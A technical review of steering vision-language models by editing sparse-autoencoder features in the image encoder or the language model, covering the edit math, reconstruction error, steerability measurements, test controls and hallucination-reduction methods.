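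Some evidence favours editing late. When Ferrando and colleagues steered at the middle of Gemma 3's encoder, the resulting descriptions beat random photographs 67.5% of the time, and this rose to 77.3% when they steered three quarters of the way through. Joseph and colleagues found that the best layer varied with the task. Removing hair colour from CLIP's judgements worked best at layers 7 and 8 of 12, and removing the background at layer 2. They suggest that diffuse features such as backgrounds are easier to separate early, before they mix with others. The gain at layer 2 was only about two percentage points, so this is still mostly a hypothesis.

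Pach and colleagues edited every patch, as did Ferrando and colleagues. That makes sense with a blank image, where all the patches are alike, but in a real photograph it also adds the pencil feature to the sky and the floor. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) describes a more selective edit for SigLIP 2 and another encoder, DINOv3. The method calculates how sensitive the target is to each patch, then edits only the smallest set of patches that accounts for 80% of the total sensitivity. It doesn't edit the CLS token or the register tokens (extra vectors in some encoders that belong to no patch).

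Edit strength has no standard scale. Pach and colleagues set a unit's activation to 100 in their main test, Kulkarni and colleagues used 50, and Joseph and colleagues went up to 150 and saw no further change beyond that. These numbers aren't comparable because each SAE has its own typical activations. In *SAE++*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tied the strength to the data. They averaged a concept's activation over the ten training images that activated it most, then used three times that value to insert the concept and minus three times to suppress it. Ferrando and colleagues tried different strengths on 500 units and chose one from the results. An edit that is too weak does nothing, and *Sparse CLIP* warns that strongly boosting a new concept can corrupt the model's output.

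### What the edit does to a patch vector

Pach and colleagues clamp a unit, meaning that they fix its activation at a chosen value α and leave the other units as they were. Before the edit, unit k contributed aₖwₖ to the reconstruction, and afterwards it contributes αwₖ. Everything else in the sum is the same, so

v̂′ = v̂ + (α − aₖ) · wₖ.

Clamping is therefore the same as rebuilding the vector and adding a multiple of one direction. The multiple depends on how active the unit already was. Two other common edits differ only in this respect:

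| Edit | Shift | Where the unit was inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp to α | (α − aₖ) · wₖ | α · wₖ |
| Add with strength α | α · wₖ | α · wₖ |
| Multiply by γ | (γ − 1) · aₖ · wₖ | none |

*From Activation to Intervention* multiplies a feature's activation, so its edit can strengthen or remove the feature where it is already present but can't insert it elsewhere. Ferrando and colleagues add to the activation instead. On a blank image where the unit is inactive, adding a value gives the same shift as clamping the unit to that value.

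For example, suppose encoder vectors have only two numbers, the pencil direction is w = (0.6, 0.8), and the pencil unit is inactive in two patches, A and B. Clamping the unit to 5 shifts both patches' vectors by 5 · (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4).

| | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector | (2, 1) | (−1, 0.5) |
| SAE reconstruction, no edit | (1.8, 1.1) | (−0.9, 0.4) |
| Reconstruction plus shift | (4.8, 5.1) | (2.1, 4.4) |
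| Original plus shift | (5, 5) | (2, 4.5) |

In a third patch where the unit was at 2, the shift would be 3 · (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4).

### Reconstruction error

The second row of the example shows a problem with clamping. The SAE's reconstruction of patch A is (1.8, 1.1) instead of (2, 1), so the language model's input has changed before anyone edits a concept. Writing e for the error v − v̂, the clamped vector is

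v̂′ = v − e + (α − aₖ) · wₖ,

and the −e is there in every patch at every strength.

This error can be large. For a 65,536-unit Matryoshka SAE at layer 22 of CLIP, Pach and colleagues report that the reconstruction explains 76.6% of the variance. With 23.4% unexplained, the error is typically about 48% (√0.234) as long as the vector's distance from the average vector. For steering, they used a different SAE, trained on patches instead of the CLS token, and its error may be larger or smaller.

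In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much reconstruction alone reduces CLIP's accuracy at classifying images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 36.3% for a CLIP model with 32-pixel patches and from 61.1% to 54.8% for one with 16-pixel patches. On CIFAR-100, another such set, the model with 16-pixel patches lost only half a percentage point. The loss evidently varies a lot with the model and the images.

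The solution is simple. Because the decoder is linear, subtracting the unedited reconstruction from the edited one leaves only the shift, and a researcher can add that to the original vector:

v′ = v + (α − aₖ) · wₖ.

When α equals the unit's existing activation, this returns exactly v. Chatzoudis and colleagues use this form, and with it the 32-pixel model scored 58.1% on Tiny-ImageNet, slightly above its normal accuracy. Their edit strengthens all the active units at once instead of inserting a concept, so the gain is little evidence about steering, but avoiding the loss is relevant to any SAE edit. They also rescale the result to the original vector's length so that a strong edit doesn't make it unusually long. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues take the same difference when they edit activations inside the language model.

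Someone who clamps a feature should compare the result with the model's answer on unedited reconstructions, because comparing it with the normal answer mixes the effect of the concept with the effect of the reconstruction error.

### Through the projector

If the projector were a single matrix P, the edit would pass through in a predictable way:

P · (v + s · w) − P · v = s · P · w, where s = α − aₖ.

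The original vector cancels out, so every patch in which the unit had the same activation gets the same shift in the language model's input, whatever else the patch shows. In the example, suppose the projector turns (x, y) into (x + y, x − y). Its output for patch A goes from (3, 1) to (10, 0), and its output for patch B goes from (−0.5, −1.5) to (6.5, −2.5). Both outputs move by (7, −1).

LLaVA-1.5's projector has a nonlinear function between its two matrices, so the cancellation fails, and the same edit to the encoder's output can change the language model's input differently for different patches. For example, if we use ReLU as a simpler stand-in for LLaVA's GELU, patch A in the example above still goes from (3, 1) to (10, 0), a shift of (7, −1). But patch B now goes from (0, 0) to (6.5, 0), a shift of (6.5, 0).

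The formula also suggests that a strong edit may replace the picture instead of adding something to it, even though the edit's direction stands for a single concept. Let u = W₁ · v be the projector's hidden numbers for a patch and g = W₁ · w the change that one unit of the edit makes to them. After the edit, hidden number i becomes GELU(uᵢ + s · gᵢ). When s is large and gᵢ is positive, this is close to uᵢ + s · gᵢ, so the information about the patch survives under a large added constant. When gᵢ is negative, the result is close to zero whatever uᵢ was, as happened to patch A's second number, which went from 1 to 0. If the signs of g are evenly split, a very strong edit reduces about half of the hidden numbers to nearly zero and leaves the rest dominated by the added constant.

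### Pencils, knives and one-word answers

Pach and colleagues placed their SAE between CLIP and the projector of LLaVA-1.5-7B and clamped the chosen unit in all 576 patches. To insert a concept, they gave the model a white image with the request "Write me a short love poem" and raised the activation of the pencil unit. Without the edit, the model wrote a love poem that mentioned the colour white. As the activation increased, the poem took on attributes of pencils and was eventually only about pencils. Units for polka dots, shipwrecks and rainbows similarly affected the titles the model invented for scientific articles.

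To suppress a concept, the researchers clamped units to negative values. They used two photographs, one of a cutting board with knives and strawberries and the other of a laptop and a holder full of pencils. As the value for the knife unit fell, the model first called the knives wooden utensils and then left them out. It also called the laptop a computer monitor before leaving it out. The descriptions still included the board, the strawberries and the pencil holder.

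Clamping the unit to a negative value does more than remove the concept. This SAE's units never go below zero in use, so clamping to 0 already removes all of the unit's contribution and affects only the patches where it was active. Clamping to −5 subtracts a further 5 · wₖ from every patch, including those without a knife. One might expect intermediate answers, such as the wooden utensils, if the unit carries only part of the evidence for a knife.

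The one-word test is more systematic than these chosen examples. Pach and colleagues asked the model "What is shown on the image? Use exactly one word." while clamping one unit at a time to 100. They then used CLIP to measure how similar the model's word was to the 16 images that activate that unit most. Steering raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259 with a white image and the first 1,000 units, and from 0.211 to 0.263 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and the first 10 units.

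CLIP similarities occupy a narrow range, so the researchers provided two reference values. ImageNet pictures paired with random class names average 0.185, and pictures paired with their correct names average 0.283. The range between them is 0.098. On the white image, the unsteered answers cover

(0.212 − 0.185) / 0.098 ≈ 28%

of that range, and the steered answers cover

(0.259 − 0.185) / 0.098 ≈ 76%.

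For the photographs, the figures are about 27% and 80%. Steering therefore moves the average answer from not much better than a random name to about three quarters of the way to a correct one.

Pach and colleagues summarise the white-image result as a relative improvement of about 22% "when considering the range" between the two reference values. But 22% is 0.259 / 0.212 − 1, which doesn't use the reference values. It measures the rise relative to a similarity of zero, although even a random name scores 0.185. The rise is 48% of the range, so the 22% figure understates the result.

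The result is an average, and the steered scores have a standard deviation of 0.036, so some units probably did little. Kulkarni and colleagues scored all 65,536 units of a similar SAE and found that only about 19% were above average for both clear meaning and effect on the answer. The first 1,000 units are also not a random sample, because they belong to the smallest nested group of the Matryoshka SAE (here the first 4,096 units), which training pushes towards broad concepts. It isn't obvious whether this makes them easier or harder to steer with than the rest.

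The test also compares steering only with no steering, so it can't show how much of the effect would come from any push of the same size. Ferrando and colleagues controlled for this in Gemma 3 by replacing the directions of 1,000 units with random ones of the same length. The resulting descriptions no longer matched the units, and generated pictures beat random photographs 43.9% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the real directions. The model and test were different, but this result makes it unlikely that Pach and colleagues saw only the effect of a large disturbance.

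### Are SAE features better than simpler directions?

The simplest alternative is to change one of the encoder's own numbers, usually called a neuron, without using an SAE. Joseph and colleagues compared the two methods on CLIP alone, measuring how each edit changed the way CLIP matches an image against a vocabulary of 5,000 words. They tested a quarter of the neurons and a quarter of the SAE units at layer 11, the last of the encoder's 12 layers. Steering the neurons could reach about 50 of the words, while steering the SAE units could reach about 550.

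That large advantage comes from the number of SAE units. A quarter of the neurons is 192, while a quarter of the SAE units is about 12,000. Per unit, the neurons reached more words. An SAE is useful here because it offers many more directions, so one of them is more likely to match the intended concept.

SAE units also did better than neurons when Joseph and colleagues edited CLIP to stop it from using hair colour to classify celebrity photographs as male or female. Setting the relevant SAE units to zero raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 77.8% to 81.1% at the best layer, while setting neurons to zero raised it to at most 78.9%. The accuracies move in steps of 0.56 points, which suggests that the group has about 180 photographs. The gain would then be about six photographs, which is weak evidence.

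A stronger competitor is the difference of means. A researcher collects vectors from images with the concept and from images without it, and subtracts one average from the other. This needs labelled examples but no SAE. The SAE equations show how the two kinds of direction are related. Each vector equals b + Σ aₖwₖ + e, so the difference between the averages is

v̄₊ − v̄₋ = Σ (āₖ₊ − āₖ₋) · wₖ + (ē₊ − ē₋),

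where the plus and minus signs mark the two sets. The difference of means contains every feature that is more common in one set than in the other. If photographs of pencils also show more paper and desks, the direction will include some paper and desk. Using the same photographs with and without the concept would avoid most of this. In exchange, the difference of means keeps whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, and it works for concepts that have no unit of their own.

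Chatzoudis and colleagues came close to a direct comparison of SAE features and CLIP's own vectors, again with CLIP as a classifier. For each test image they retrieved similar images, split them by whether they had the same label, and moved the test image's vector along the difference between the two groups. They did this with SAE features and, apparently by the same procedure, with CLIP's vectors directly. Neither version was clearly better. When they used the true labels of the retrieved images and the model with 32-pixel patches, the SAE version scored 82.0% against 81.9% on CIFAR-100 and 58.8% against 56.4% on bird species, but 73.3% against 80.4% on Tiny-ImageNet. The difference of means is a sensible first choice when good examples of the concept are available, while an SAE is more useful when there are no examples or when the concept always appears together with something else.

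One can also edit several SAE units together, since an SAE often splits a concept among them. Zhao and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions found by the first, so that related units, such as those for trucks and jeeps, fall into a group for vehicles. They then steered the encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B on 1,000 cases, with 100 photographs for each of ten concepts. They used four language models to judge whether the concept had appeared in the answer or disappeared from it.

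| Edit | Concept inserted | Concept suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Random concepts | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Best single unit in the group | 59.9% | 34.1% |
| Whole group | 71.0% | 40.1% |

The group does better, but the test favours it because the target was the group's broad concept rather than a single unit's narrower one. Suppression is clearly harder than insertion. Random edits make the concept vanish in 12.4% of cases, so a good part of the 40.1% may be due to general disturbance.

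Adding more units doesn't always help. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that in language models, the harm from lower-ranked units can outweigh the benefit of the best ones. Adding units whose directions are similar to those already chosen gave better results. Joseph and colleagues used a similar method to find features of written text in CLIP. They started with units that were more active on images with a word added, then included others that pointed in a similar direction, for a total of 495 of the 49,152 units. Even a concept as ordinary as "there is writing in this picture" may therefore need hundreds of directions rather than one.

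## Judging whether an edit is reliable

LLaVA's poem about pencils shows that editing one feature can change an answer. Anyone who wants to rely on such edits also needs to know how often they work and what else they change. Published success rates vary widely, largely because researchers have measured different things.

### What a sound test needs

The researcher should choose the features before seeing any results. Joseph and colleagues found about 100 features, out of 12,000 tested, that moved all of CLIP's probability onto a single concept. That is less than 1%, but more than enough to supply all of a paper's examples. A random sample avoids this problem and doesn't have to be large. If 19% of features work, a sample of 300 will usually give an estimate within about 4 percentage points, while with 10 features the error can exceed 20 points. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with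 Weight Regularization* (2026) took this approach with language models. It drew 300 active features at random from each SAE, steered each one on three prompts, and used GPT-5.1 to judge whether the text had moved towards the feature's concept. It dropped features without a valid description, so its success rates apply only to features that a language model could describe.

The test also needs a control of equal size. If an edit shifts patch i by sᵢ · w, the control shifts it by sᵢ · ‖w‖ · r, where r is a random direction of length 1. Clamping gives a different sᵢ in each patch, so the control must match the edit's size in each one. A stricter control uses the direction of another SAE unit, because a learned direction may disturb the model more than a random one.

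In language models, testing features one at a time doesn't show that a combined edit is safe. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, suppressed three related features of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, while it wrote recipes and instructions for changing a tyre, which were unrelated to those features. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount. Suppressing any one of the three features at the same setting left the answers intact. The random directions also did some damage, reducing the normal variety of words by about a third.

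Testing an edit at one strength isn't enough, because its effect can change as the strength increases. In the same study, one feature seemed to represent the model's disclaimers about being an AI. Without an edit, the model gave such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. At a strength of 500, it often wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead, and at 1,000 the disclaimers were gone. These strengths are hard to interpret without the typical length of the activations, which was 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B but 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. Reporting strength as a fraction of that length would make studies easier to compare.

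Finally, the test should include real photographs and questions about things the edit isn't meant to affect. A blank image is the easiest case because it has no other content to compete with the added concept and no details that the edit could erase.

### How many features steer LLaVA?

Kulkarni and colleagues ran Pach and colleagues' one-word test on all 65,536 units of their SAE, using a white image. Their steerability score is the similarity, measured by a separate text-embedding model, between the word LLaVA outputs and the name CLIP-Dissect gives the unit. Their interpretability score measures how well that name fits the unit's activations. Each score counts as high if it is above its average across all units.

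| | High steerability | Low steerability |
|---|---|---|
| High interpretability | 18.8% | 19.9% |
| Low interpretability | 25.0% | 36.3% |

About 49% of the interpretable units were steerable, compared with 41% of the rest. Being interpretable is therefore only a weak sign that a unit will steer the answer.

The shares depend on the cut-off. The average steerability score was 0.232, while CLIP's own neurons at the same layer averaged 0.173. When Kulkarni and colleagues used the neurons' average as the cut-off, the share of units with both properties rose from 18.8% to 29.1%, and the total share of steerable units rose from 44% to 73%. Neither cut-off measures how often LLaVA gave the right word. The share of units whose concept the model names would be more useful to someone planning an edit.

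The steerability score also depends on whether CLIP-Dissect names the unit correctly. A misnamed unit can steer LLaVA consistently towards its real concept and still score badly. This may explain why some units scored low on both measures. Kulkarni and colleagues describe that group as largely inactive. In their supplement, however, only 4 of the 65,536 units never activated, and removing a unit from the low-scoring group increased the reconstruction error about four times as much as removing one from the high-scoring group. Many of the low-scoring units evidently carry information about images, even if no name on the list fits them.

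Some concepts a user may want to steer have no unit for it. Coverage was 96.3% on the easiest list but only 28.0% on a list of 20,000 common English words, partly because many common words don't name anything visible. But a concept counts as covered even if its only unit doesn't steer the model.

### Replacing the weak units

Kulkarni and colleagues propose a remedy called a concept bottleneck sparse autoencoder (CB-SAE). They add each unit's two scores, keep the best 30,000 units, and delete the rest. Next they take a list of wanted concepts, remove those that the kept units already cover, and train one new unit for each of the others, about 2,170 in total. The old units stay frozen during this training, which has three objectives:

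- The old and new units together should reconstruct the encoder's vector.
- Each new unit should activate when a separate, smaller CLIP model detects its concept in the image.
- When the reconstruction goes back through the new units, they should still detect the right concepts. This is meant to make their directions effective for steering.

In LLaVA-1.5, the average interpretability score rose from 0.154 to 0.244, and the steerability score on a white image rose from 0.203 to 0.250. (The starting score is lower than the earlier 0.232, perhaps because the list of names was different.) LLaVA with a different encoder, DINOv2, improved only from 0.177 to 0.189. Across these two models and an image generator, the paper reports average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability.

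Most of the gain in steerability comes from deleting the units that scored badly:

| Units in LLaVA-1.5 | Average steerability, white image |
|---|---|
| All original units | 0.203 |
| Deleted units | 0.162 |
| Kept units | 0.252 |
| New concept units | 0.219 |
| Complete CB-SAE | 0.250 |

The kept units steer no better than before. Their average steerability is higher because it was one of the criteria for keeping them, and that average might be lower with another prompt or on photographs. The new units are the more useful result because they cover concepts that previously had no unit and steer slightly better than the average original unit. They still fail sometimes. For example, setting the new unit for "canine" made LLaVA answer "computer".

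### Steerability in CLIP's own output

Joseph and colleagues report that 10 to 15% of features in CLIP's deeper layers are steerable, but they measured this without a language model. They compared each image with 5,000 words and turned the similarities into probabilities. If P(w) is the probability of word w before the edit and P′(w) its probability afterwards, the score is

S = Σ (P′(w) − P(w))²,

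summed over the words and averaged over the images. An edit that moves all the probability onto one previously unlikely word scores about 1. If it divides the probability equally among n such words, the score is about n · (1/n)² = 1/n. The cut-off of 0.10 therefore corresponds to roughly ten words. At a strength of 150, 1,322 of the 12,000 features passed, or 11%.

This score measures how concentrated an edit's effect is on a few words, regardless of what they mean. A feature that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would score as well as one that promoted two names for the same thing. The formula also counts decreases in probability, so an edit that only scattered a confident prediction could pass. Some of the features that failed had almost no effect, and others spread probability over hundreds or thousands of words. Joseph and colleagues suggest that some of these features might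 need to act with others, or that the vocabulary lacked the right word.

It would be wrong to conclude from 11% and 44% that features steer LLaVA four times as often as they steer CLIP. The tests have almost nothing in common:

| | Joseph and colleagues | Kulkarni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Smaller CLIP, last layer | Larger CLIP, second-to-last layer |
| SAE | ReLU | Matryoshka |
| Output | CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words | LLaVA's one-word answer |
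| What scores well | A change concentrated on a few words | A word close to the unit's name |
| Cut-off | Fixed at 0.10 | Average of all units |

Kulkarni and colleagues provide some evidence that steerability depends on the model that receives the features. They compared steerability scores for 1,329 concepts found in the CB-SAEs of both LLaVA and UnCLIP, an image generator that also uses CLIP. The correlation was only 0.06, so a concept's score in one system predicted almost nothing about its score in the other. However, the two systems use different CLIP models and layers, so the receiving model may not be the only reason for the low correlation.

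### Can the language model name the feature?

Ferrando and colleagues have the best controls of these studies. They added features to a blank image and scored Gemma 3's descriptions of them in four ways. The first score is the overlap between the regions of a photograph where the feature is active and the regions that a segmentation model marks as fitting the description. The second and third use pictures generated from the description, and the fourth is the CLIP similarity between the description and the images that activate the feature most. The table gives results for 1,000 features with the 27-billion-parameter model.

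| Measure | Unit's own direction | Random direction | Another unit's direction | Description from top images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with active regions | 0.204 | 0.149 | 0.138 | 0.206 |
| Generated picture activates the unit more than a random photograph | 69.1% | 43.9% | 44.8% | 74.0% |
| Unit's response to generated pictures | 0.353 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.365 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.186 | 0.179 | 0.161 | 0.190 |

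The unit's own direction beats both controls on every measure, so the language model receives information about the particular feature. The response to generated pictures is a more useful measure than CLIP similarity because it separates a real direction from a random one very clearly, while CLIP similarity hardly separates them.

Descriptions from the top images were better on all four measures here. At a later layer of the encoder, steering scored higher on overlap (0.204 against 0.194) but trailed on most of the other measures. When the two methods gave similar descriptions of a unit, the description from the top images tended to be more accurate, so checking whether they agree is a quick way to shortlist features before a full steering test.

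Steering produced better descriptions with the 27-billion-parameter language model than with the 4-billion-parameter one, even though the encoder and features were the same. A poor result with a small language model may therefore be due to its limited ability to describe what it receives, and the same edit could work better with a larger model.

However, naming a feature is easier than controlling an answer about a photograph. The prompt stated that the image highlighted some element and asked Gemma 3 to describe that element, which encourages the model to name whatever it finds.

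### Edits on real images

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to remove or replace one object in each of 100 photographs. Each object filled 2 to 30% of the picture. They used a language model to judge whether each edit had worked and whether the new description included details that weren't in the photograph. They tested two kinds of SAE on CLIP, one attributed to Pach and colleagues and one called PatchSAE.

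| Edit to CLIP | Remove: clean / invented details / failed | Replace: clean / invented details / failed |
|---|---|---|
| Pach and colleagues' method, all patches | 11 / 84 / 5 | 8 / 49 / 43 |
| Same method, object's patches only | 24 / 23 / 53 | 23 / 14 / 63 |
| PatchSAE, object's patches only | 5 / 55 / 40 | 34 / 31 / 35 |

Checking only whether the object's name is gone can make an edit look more reliable than it is. Editing every patch removed the object from 95 of 100 descriptions, but 84 of those descriptions also contained invented content. In one example, an attempt to turn a cat on a sofa into a dog produced a description of a person in a blue jacket standing by a fence.

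Restricting the edit to the object's patches led to fewer inventions but more failures. A likely reason is that CLIP doesn't keep information about an object in the patches that show it. When Kravets and colleagues traced concepts back to patches, the most active patch was inside the object's bounding box only 20% of the time for CLIP, compared with 93% for DINOv2.

These figures may understate how well encoder edits work. Kravets and colleagues compared these edits with their own method, which works inside the language model. They also describe the first SAE as trained on CLIP's summary token, whereas Pach and colleagues steered LLaVA with an SAE trained on patches. Kravets and colleagues ran no random-direction control, so it isn't clear how many of the removals came from editing the chosen concept and how many from general disruption.

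Ambiguous pictures are a less demanding test because the encoder already detects both interpretations. In *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, Agate (2026) steered LLaVA-1.6 with the average direction of 15 SAE features for each interpretation, at strengths that doubled from 0.5 up to 16. Agate rejected any strength that raised the captions' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text, to more than 1.2 times that of the unsteered captions.

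The model originally described a duck in 11 of 12 versions of the duck-rabbit drawing. At the highest strength, it described a rabbit in 4 of them. For seven drawings that can show either a young or an old woman, no caption mentioned either interpretation at any strength, although the descriptions of hair and clothing changed. Agate concludes that the obstacle is in the language model.

The samples are too small to establish a difference between the two kinds of drawing. If both were equally easy to change, all four successes would fall among the duck-rabbit drawings by chance about 13% of the time. The model never specified whether the woman was young or old in its unsteered captions, but it did when asked directly. Steering it while asking that question would have better tested whether the edit affected perceived age. Agate acknowledges that the study lacks random-feature controls.

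### When the output breaks down

*Sparse CLIP* reports the largest test on photographs, which used all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. For each image, the researchers set the features most associated with the correct label to zero and raised those for a randomly chosen label. They then asked the model to name the main subject in a short answer, and they varied the strength of the edit and the number of features changed.

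Answers moved towards the new label, but at high strengths, using more features sharply raised the risk of corruption. The researchers settled on a strength of 2.0 with only one or two features. That strength doesn't carry over to an SAE on ordinary CLIP, because they had trained this encoder to produce sparse features. Combining high strength with many features is probably still risky there, since adding more directions usually makes the total shift larger.

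*Sparse CLIP* measured corruption by counting abnormally long answers, which would miss short answers that are wrong. Movement away from the correct label is also weak evidence of control, because nonsense answers move away from it too. *Revis* (2026), a study of how to stop vision-language models from inventing objects, reports an extreme case of a broken model scoring well. At a steering strength of about 0.7, an existing method reduced the score for invented objects to zero because the model was giving empty or endlessly repeated answers, which contained no objects to count.

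Automatic checks can miss such failures. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings where the usual detectors for loops and abnormal length found no breakdown, even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. They also warn against relying on the probability that the unsteered model assigns to the text, since repetitive phrases can score well. Agate's limit on perplexity has the same weakness. It makes sense to also measure word variety and read a random sample of the answers.

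Four signs of failure deserve separate checks:

- **Off-topic text.** The answer mentions people, objects or places that are neither in the picture nor part of the edit. These answers should stay in the total when calculating a success rate. Including them lowers the 93.0% that Gavrikov and colleagues reported for the red object to somewhere between 67% and 82%.
- **Repetition.** The model repeats a phrase, returns nothing, or uses far fewer different words than before. A short prompt such as "use exactly one word" hides this, so the test needs some longer answers.
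- **The concept appears whatever the question.** After an edit that adds a pencil, the model may answer "pencil" when someone asks about the weather or the colour of a wall. Questions to which the concept would be a wrong answer reveal this quickly.
- **Lost detail elsewhere.** The main object changes as intended, but the model can no longer count the other objects or read a sign behind them. The check is to ask the same factual questions before and after the edit and compare the accuracy. Joseph and colleagues did something similar for their written-text features, and found that disabling them lowered CLIP's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 0.7 percentage points.

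## Choosing between the encoder and the language model

Someone who controls the whole model can also edit the language model, often with the same kind of vector. In a LLaVA-style model, an edit to the encoder can depend only on the image, because the encoder never receives the question. Activations inside the language model already combine the image with the question, so an edit there can depend on both.

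The choice between the encoder and the language model matters when the right behaviour depends on the question. Suppose a user shows the model a red car and asks for its colour, first with the options red, blue and green, then with only blue and green. The model should answer the first time and decline the second. The encoder's output is the same both times, and so is any edit to it, so the language model has to make the distinction. A developer could write separate code that checks the question and switches the edit on or off, but that code would then have to do the hard part, which is deciding whether the model should answer.

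Editing the language model cannot recover visual detail that the encoder has dropped, but it can change what the model reports seeing. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave PaliGemma2-10B a plain yellow-orange image and added a direction for "red" at the image positions in layer 20 of its language model. As they increased the strength, the most likely colour word changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. The direction came from an SAE for Gemma-2-9B, the text-only model inside PaliGemma2-10B. Encoder edits and language-model edits therefore don't separate cleanly into control over what the model sees and control over how it answers.

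An encoder edit has the practical advantage that it can't affect conversations without images, because the encoder doesn't run in them. A vector added throughout the language model changes those conversations too, unless the operator turns it off for them.

### Reducing invented objects

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison between editing the encoder and editing the language model in *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*. Their method, Visual and Textual Intervention (VTI), edits both components to stop the model from mentioning objects that aren't in the picture. They also tested each edit alone.

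VTI's encoder edit is based on the finding that mild noise in an image changes about 15% of the encoder's features a lot. Averaging the features over many noisy copies reduces invented objects, but requires running the encoder many times for every image. VTI instead estimates the effect of averaging once, from 50 example images. It masks random patches in copies of each image, subtracts the normal activations from the average over the masked copies, and keeps the main direction of the difference. It then adds this direction at every layer and position of the encoder. For the language model, VTI compares activations for correct captions with activations for versions into which a GPT model inserted errors.

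They then had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 COCO photographs and compared the objects in each description with the objects in the picture.

| Edit | Descriptions with an invented object | Invented share of all objects mentioned | Share of real objects mentioned | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 15.2% | 75.2% | 102.2 |
| Encoder only | 43.2% | 12.7% | 78.6% | 93.4 |
| Language model only | 41.0% | 12.9% | 78.3% | 92.2 |
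| Both | 35.8% | 11.1% | 76.8% | 93.8 |

The two single edits did about equally well, as the two-point gap between them is within sampling error for 500 descriptions. InstructBLIP showed the same pattern, with 54.0% of descriptions containing an invented object before editing, 49.1% and 48.7% with the single edits, and 43.4% with both. In LLaVA-1.5, the combined reduction of 15.2 points is close to the sum of the separate ones (7.8 and 10.0), even though the combined version used the encoder edit at half strength. This suggests that the edits correct partly different errors, although a stronger single edit might have achieved the same reduction.

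Liu and colleagues also report that the encoder edit worked better on questions about the attributes of objects, while the language-model edit worked better on counting and on questions about things that aren't there. One would expect this division, but the evidence for it is weak. There were probably only 12 questions of each type, since the published averages for each type all look like multiples of one twelfth.

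Part of the improvement comes from shorter descriptions. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the score of the end-of-text marker with that of its highest-scoring alternative on the same text, with and without VTI. VTI consistently narrowed the gap, so the model tended to stop earlier. In the table above, each single edit shortened descriptions by 9 to 10% but reduced the share of descriptions with an invented object by 15 to 20%, and the model mentioned slightly more of the real objects. Stopping early is therefore unlikely to explain the whole reduction, unless most invented objects appear near the end.

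The loss of general ability is more worrying. In a test reported in *Revis*, VTI lowered the share of descriptions with an invented object from 14.0% to 9.0%, but it also lowered the score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual reasoning, from 70.2 to 56.4. Neither this test nor the analysis by Zhang and colleagues separates the encoder edit from the language-model edit, so it isn't clear which one causes the loss.

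*SAVE* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) edited only the language model and compared the result with VTI. LLaVA-1.6 answered 10,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. For each SAE feature, the researchers subtracted how often it was active during wrong answers from how often it was active during correct ones, then steered with the feature that had the largest difference. The share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 31.2% to 21.4%, compared with 29.4% for VTI. Steering with the feature most specific to wrong answers raised the share to 38.0%, and random features gave results between 21.4% and 38.0%, so the choice of feature mattered.

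VTI edits both the encoder and the language model, so this result doesn't show that editing the language model works better. On a second model, LLaVA-NeXT-8B, fewer descriptions contained an invented object with SAVE than with VTI (28.0% against 32.8%), but a smaller share of all mentioned objects were invented with VTI (5.4% against 7.0%). SAVE also depends heavily on using a single feature. With the top three features, the rate in LLaVA-1.6 was 30.2%, almost the same as with no edit. For this task, finding a good direction seems to matter more than whether it is applied in the encoder or the language model.

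### Spatial questions and declining to answer

Gan and colleagues also used text-derived vectors to improve answers about where objects are and how many there are. They ran sentences about a concept, such as spatial relations, through the text-only parent model. They took the average activation at the words that express the concept and subtracted the average at the other words in the same sentences. They then added the result to the language model's activations at the text positions, the image positions or both. The table shows accuracy on 150 spatial questions.

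| Model | No edit | Best prompt | Text positions | Image positions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0% | 74.0% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3% | 77.3% | 83.3% | 78.7% | 83.3% |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 80.7% |

An encoder edit changes the image positions directly and can affect the text positions only through them. In all three models, changing the text positions gave the larger gain, which suggests that part of the problem lies in how the language model handles the question. This evidence is indirect, because an encoder edit would not produce the same change as a vector from a text model. The gains are also small, with the largest only 11 questions. For counting, vectors made in the same way from sentences about counting added at most four correct answers out of 150.

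The gains were larger on five other test sets, where the researchers kept the layer and strength they had already chosen. Accuracy rose by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.0 for prompting. Most of the gain came from CLEVR, a test of counting simple shapes in computer-generated scenes, where Idefics3-8B's accuracy rose from 59.8% to 94.0%. The encoder must already have supplied enough information to count the shapes, so in that case the language model was the right place to intervene. It is also the right place to intervene for the blue banana, because the language model receives the visible colour but may still answer "yellow".

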